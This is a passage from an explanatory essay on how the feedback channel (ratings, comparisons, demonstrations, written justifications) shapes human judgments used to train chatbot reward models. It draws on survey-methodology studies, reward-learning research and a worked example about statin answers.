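The adjusted telephone answers are close to the web answers, but this doesn't show that they are more accurate. The methods remove the estimated difference between the modes, and would have done so even if the telephone answers had been the honest ones. Kolenikov and Kennedy say that without records to check against, it is hard to know whether an adjustment helps. They found only one U.S. federal or academic survey that adjusted its official estimates for mode effects.

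Adjustment also adds uncertainty, because the size of the mode effect has to be estimated. Imputation raised the standard error of the telephone figure for helping neighbours from 6.4 to 9.5 points. The standard error for the whole sample rose only from 2.0 to 2.1 points, because most people had answered on the web.

Imputation could work for ratings too, since it extends to scales with several points. But it assumes that the channel shifts everyone's answers in the same direction. When the survey asked about supernatural miracles, telephone respondents were more likely both to agree strongly and to disagree. A single shift can't correct that, nor could it correct for some annotators using the ends of a scale more than others do.

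One correction may not suit every quality either. Silverwood and colleagues report that the mode effect estimated from re-interviews in the Dutch health survey was 15.2 points for using non-prescribed medicine, 5.8 for being in good health and −0.6 (indistinguishable from zero) for smoking. Similarly, a developer who estimated how rating affects judgments of accuracy would need a separate estimate for readability.

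The choice of adjustment method also matters. In *Adjusting measurement bias in sequential mixed-mode surveys using re-interview data*, Klausch, Schouten and colleagues (2017) simulated several ways of using re-interviews and found that their performance depended strongly on the kind of measurement error present. One method did particularly well in every scenario tested, but real feedback may contain errors the simulations left out.

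A developer without an overlap sample can still use *sensitivity analysis* to work out how big a mode effect would have to be to change a conclusion. In an example from Silverwood and colleagues, women were 1.57 times as likely as men to report depression. More women than men had answered on the web (90.4% against 82.6%), and an earlier study found that people report depression 1.23 times as often on the web. That difference in web use could produce a ratio of only about 1.015 between women and men.

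The same reasoning applies to annotators. Suppose pharmacists favour the dense statin answer 70% of the time and crowd workers favour it 50% of the time. Ratings make up 80% of the pharmacists' feedback but only 60% of the crowd workers'. If rating raises support for the dense answer by 15 points, the difference in channels explains 0.2 × 15 = 3 points of the 20-point gap.

### Keeping the mix constant

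A developer who mainly wants to know whether users' preferences are changing can keep each channel's weight fixed from year to year. Suppose 60% of ratings and 45% of comparisons favour accuracy. If ratings make up 80% of the feedback one year and 20% the next, the overall figure falls from 57% to 48%, although nobody has changed their mind. Weighting the two channels equally in both years gives 52.5% each time.

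In the Dutch Labour Force Survey, the shares of web, telephone and face-to-face interviews varied from month to month. In *Estimating unemployment levels using a mix of three interview modes*, Buelens and van den Brakel (2016) reweighted 36 months of answers to a fixed mix. They also tried correcting the answers directly and then combining the modes in the same proportions. The two methods gave almost identical estimates of the number of unemployed people.

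Both methods assume that people with the same age, income and other recorded characteristics don't differ systematically by the mode they used. Buelens and van den Brakel describe a way to test this. Reweighting should not change figures taken from official registers, because the survey mode can't affect those. A developer could run a similar check on the subjects of the questions or the length of the answers. If reweighting by channel changes the share of questions about drugs, the channels contain different items and the developer needs to correct for that too.

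Reweighting the data to a constant mix of channels leaves the mode effect in place. That is fine for tracking a trend, but a reward model trained on the reweighted data would learn the same compromise between the channels every year.

### One scale for ratings and comparisons

Pérez-Ortiz, Mikhailiuk and colleagues (2020), in *From Pairwise Comparisons and Rating to a Unified Quality Scale*, combine ratings and comparisons more directly. They worked mostly on image quality, but the mathematics also suits chatbot answers. Each answer has one quality score, which produces both kinds of feedback:

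**average rating = a × quality + b**

**share who choose the first answer = Φ(0.67 × (quality of the first − quality of the second))**

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a share between 0 and 1. The factor 0.67 sets the unit so that 75% of people choose the better answer when the gap is 1, and 91% do when it is 2. *a* and *b* convert quality into points on the rating scale.

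Suppose a developer has this feedback on four answers:

| Answer | Comparisons | Average rating | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 91% prefer it to B | 6.0 | 2 |
| B | See A and C | 3.0 | 0 |
| C | 75% prefer it to B | None | 1 |
| D | None | 5.4 | 1.6 |

Only differences in quality matter, so we can set B to 0. The comparisons then put A at 2 and C at 1. A and B also have ratings, which link the two kinds of feedback. A gap of 2 in quality corresponds to 3 rating points, so *a* is 1.5 and *b* is 3. D's quality is therefore (5.4 − 3) ÷ 1.5 = 1.6. The model predicts that 66% of people would choose D over C, although nobody compared them and nobody rated C. (With real data, the method fits all the scores at once and allows for noise in both channels.)

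This method makes good use of incomplete data. It also removes some mode effects automatically, because an offset that is the same for every answer changes only *b* and cancels in the differences between answers.

The two answers in the overlap determine *a* and *b* exactly, so testing the model requires a third answer. The model predicts an average rating of 4.5 for C. If its average rating were 6.5, higher than A's, no positive *a* could fit both that rating and the comparisons, which put C below A.

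### When rescaling cannot restore the order

Such a conflict could arise if people gave different weights to accuracy and readability in each channel. Take the pharmacist whose weights were 0.7 and 0.3 when rating but 0.5 each when comparing, and add a balanced answer and a poor one to the two statin answers:

| Answer | Accuracy | Readability | Value when rating | Value when comparing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
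| Balanced | 8 | 8 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Dense | 9 | 4 | 7.5 | 6.5 |
| Readable | 6 | 9 | 6.9 | 7.5 |
| Poor | 3 | 3 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

The two channels rank the dense and readable answers in opposite orders, even though their values correlate at 0.96. Neither adding a constant to the ratings nor stretching the scale can undo this reversal. A developer who looked only at the correlation might conclude that the channels measure the same thing.

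A correction that depends on the content can convert the rating column into the comparison column. Here, subtracting 0.2 × (accuracy − readability) from each rating gives an exact match. For the dense answer, the result is 7.5 − 0.2 × 5 = 6.5.

To make this correction, the developer has to measure accuracy and readability separately and have enough overlap to estimate how their weights change. If the weight of an unmeasured quality, such as warmth, changed, the correction would miss it. Even a perfect correction only predicts what the pharmacist would have said when comparing, and can't establish that the pharmacist should give readability half the weight.

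Some information is also missing from the start. If an annotator pasted in a chatbot's text as a demonstration, no statistical method can recover the answer they would have written.

### Training on several channels

Machine-learning researchers have mostly tried to combine channels by allowing for a different amount of error in each. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal and colleagues use data on people's behavior to estimate a separate β (how reliably people pick the better option) for each channel. This improved the learned rewards in simulations and in a study with people, but assuming too high a β could make them much worse.

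If one option is better by 1, someone with β = 2 picks it 88% of the time, while someone with β = 0.5 picks it only 62% of the time. A single choice therefore favors the chosen option by odds of about 7 to 1 when the first person makes it, but only 1.6 to 1 when the second does. A learner that assumes β = 2 for everyone will draw strong conclusions from clumsy demonstrations.

Ghosal and colleagues found that fitting β helped even when people had systematic biases. But if the pharmacist's ratings consistently favour the dense answer and most other feedback favours the readable one, the fitted β for ratings will fall, and the model will treat a consistent opinion as random error.

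Another approach uses the channels in sequence. DemPref, which Palan and colleagues tested on a robot arm, first makes a rough estimate of the reward from demonstrations, then chooses comparisons to refine that estimate. This avoids wasting comparisons on behaviour that nobody wants and gives people a chance to correct their demonstrations.

How much the comparisons can correct depends on how much weight the method gives the demonstrations. Suppose the odds start even, and each of five demonstrations quadruples the odds that the person cares mostly about avoiding the block. Together they raise the odds to 4⁵ = 1,024 to 1. If each comparison then halves those odds, it takes ten comparisons to get back to even, since 2¹⁰ is also 1,024.

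Metz and colleagues combined six types of feedback by training a reward model on each and averaging the models' predictions. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the average did as well as the best single type. In Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot, it did no better than a typical single type, and sometimes worse. Preliminary tests suggested that combining a careful selection of types worked better than combining all six.

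Those mixed results came from simulated feedback with no mode effects. Metz and colleagues also found that a learned reward's correlation with the true reward was a poor predictor of how well the robot performed. So even a good match between channels on test items may not predict how a trained system will behave.

Developers who combine data must also decide how to handle ties, which are common in ratings but impossible in forced choices. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* keeps finer judgments by turning them into probabilities, so that "slightly better" might count as a 60% preference, and finds that including some tied pairs improves reward models. By contrast, Wang and colleagues discarded the 22% of their pairs whose average preference was close to zero, because they considered those labels unreliable.

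### What a benchmark score measures

The best head-to-head test with human feedback comes from Wang and colleagues, whose annotators rated pairs of answers, compared them and wrote justifications. The researchers trained reward models on each kind of feedback, starting from the same Llama 3.1 model, and tested them on RewardBench. This benchmark measures how often a reward model prefers the answer labelled better in 2,985 pairs. The overall score averages four categories, and the table also shows the score for one of them, reasoning, which covers mathematics and code.

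| Training feedback | Overall | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons, ignoring the strength of preference | 91.5 | 97.9 |
| Comparisons, with strong preferences counting for more | 92.7 | 96.0 |
| Ratings of helpfulness | 93.0 | 95.8 |
| Ratings, then comparisons ignoring strength | 92.7 | 95.4 |
| Ratings, then comparisons with strength | 93.7 | 96.7 |
| Written justifications | 88.1 | 84.9 |

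Wang and colleagues conclude that the format matters little as long as the training method uses all the information in it. The overall scores support this for ratings and comparisons, because the 0.3-point gap is smaller than the sampling error, which is about half a point for a test of this size. However, carry-over from the ratings to the comparisons probably made the two datasets more alike.

The evidence that combining formats helps is weaker. The best combination beat ratings alone by 0.7 points, but combining formats without using strength of preference slightly lowered the score. The researchers compared several methods on the same benchmark, which tends to inflate the best method's score.

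People's reasons may be informative even though the models trained on justifications scored low. Unlike the others, those models read both answers together and wrote an explanation before choosing, which Wang and colleagues suspect is a harder task. The same set-up scored 90.0 when it learned only to name the better answer, so learning to write the explanations lowered the score by about two points. The researchers caution that they had only about 6,600 training tasks and that annotators wrote their reasons in free form.

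It's also unclear how well these scores measure whether a reward model is right. Every RewardBench item is a comparison, and for some items GPT-4 decided which answer was better. In one category, the best model by Wang and colleagues was within about 2 points of another leading model on items labelled by people, but 11 to 19 points behind it on items labelled by GPT-4. The other model's training data seems to have included GPT-4's judgments, so part of its advantage was probably agreement with GPT-4.

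The reasoning items are a better test of correctness, because a proof or a program is right or wrong whatever the feedback channel. On these items, the model trained on plain comparisons did best, although it had the lowest overall score of the models trained on ratings or comparisons. This shows that the ranking of channels can depend on what the test measures, but one set of training runs isn't enough to conclude that comparisons are better for reasoning.

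### Choosing the reference channel

The choice of reference can matter more than the choice of adjustment method. In the Dutch health survey, 78.5% of people who answered on the web said they were in good health. Silverwood and colleagues report that adjusting to a face-to-face reference raises this to 85.3%. Assuming that the truth lies midway between the modes gives 81.9%. The midpoint is a reasonable compromise when a survey has many purposes and no mode is best for all of them, but the truth may lie elsewhere.

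An outside criterion is a better basis for the choice. *Validating Vignette and Conjoint Survey Experiments Against Real-World Behavior* (Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto, 2015) used an unusually good one, the results of Swiss citizenship votes. Some Swiss municipalities used to decide by secret ballot whether to grant citizenship to individual immigrants, and voters received a short description of each applicant. The researchers could measure how much characteristics such as country of origin had affected these votes. They then described similar applicants to Swiss respondents in several survey formats and checked which format produced effects closest to those in the real votes.

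The most accurate format showed two applicants side by side in a table. On average, its estimates of how much each quality mattered were within about two percentage points of those from the real votes. It is a little surprising that this format did better than descriptions of one person at a time, because voters accepted or rejected each applicant separately. Seeing two people together may have made respondents read more carefully.

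The result is encouraging for comparisons, but I wouldn't choose a reference channel for chatbot feedback based on it. The respondents were judging immigrants for citizenship, the surveys took place years after the votes, and we can learn from a vote what people did but not whether they were right to do it. The more useful lesson is to test each channel against decisions that people have really made.

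For medical answers, a developer could give each statin answer to patients and later ask whether they should stop drinking grapefruit juice while taking their own statin. The test would show whether people who read the dense answer give up halfway and guess, and how many patients on pravastatin the readable answer misleads. The developer could then see which channel better predicts the answer that leaves more patients correctly informed.

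Different qualities of an answer may need to be checked against different references. We can use a pharmacology database to check whether pravastatin belongs in the list, and we can test whether patients understood an answer. But we can't use such tests to determine how many confused readers are as bad as one misled reader, or which of two jokes is funnier.

### When to keep the disagreement

If a developer has no good reason to prefer one channel, they can keep each channel's answers separate and send the items on which the channels disagree to a reviewer. This costs more than adjusting, and most of the disagreements sent will be noise unless the developer selects them carefully.

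Suppose 1,000 people each judge one pair of answers both by rating and by comparing, and 100 of them have opposite preferences in the two channels. In each channel, a single judgment matches the person's preference for that channel 80% of the time. About 68 of the 100 real conflicts will show up as disagreements, but so will 288 of the other 900 pairs, by chance. If every disagreement is sent for review, fewer than one in five of the reviewed pairs will be a real conflict.

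Asking everyone to judge twice in each channel helps. If the developer reviews a pair only when both ratings favour one answer and both comparisons favour the other, about 41 real conflicts and 46 false alarms remain, so nearly half the reviews are now worthwhile. However, this method requires twice as many judgments and misses 59 of the real conflicts. It may be best to reserve it for subjects where a mistake could hurt someone.

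Adjustment makes more sense than review when the mode effect is roughly the same for every item or depends on qualities the developer can measure. It is also the only practical choice for very large datasets. Review makes more sense when the mode changes which of two answers ranks higher and the choice between them has consequences, as it does for a patient taking a statin.

Mode effects also influence reviewers. A reviewer who sees both answers side by side is making a comparison, and one who has to write a justification may lean towards whatever is easiest to defend. Showing reviewers the ratings, comparisons and critiques together and asking what is missing from each should help.

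Some conflicts between channels can be resolved without choosing one over the other. Deleting pravastatin from the readable answer would make it both short and correct. If people's ratings favour the dense answer because it is accurate, and their comparisons favour the original readable one because it is clear, the corrected answer should do well in both.
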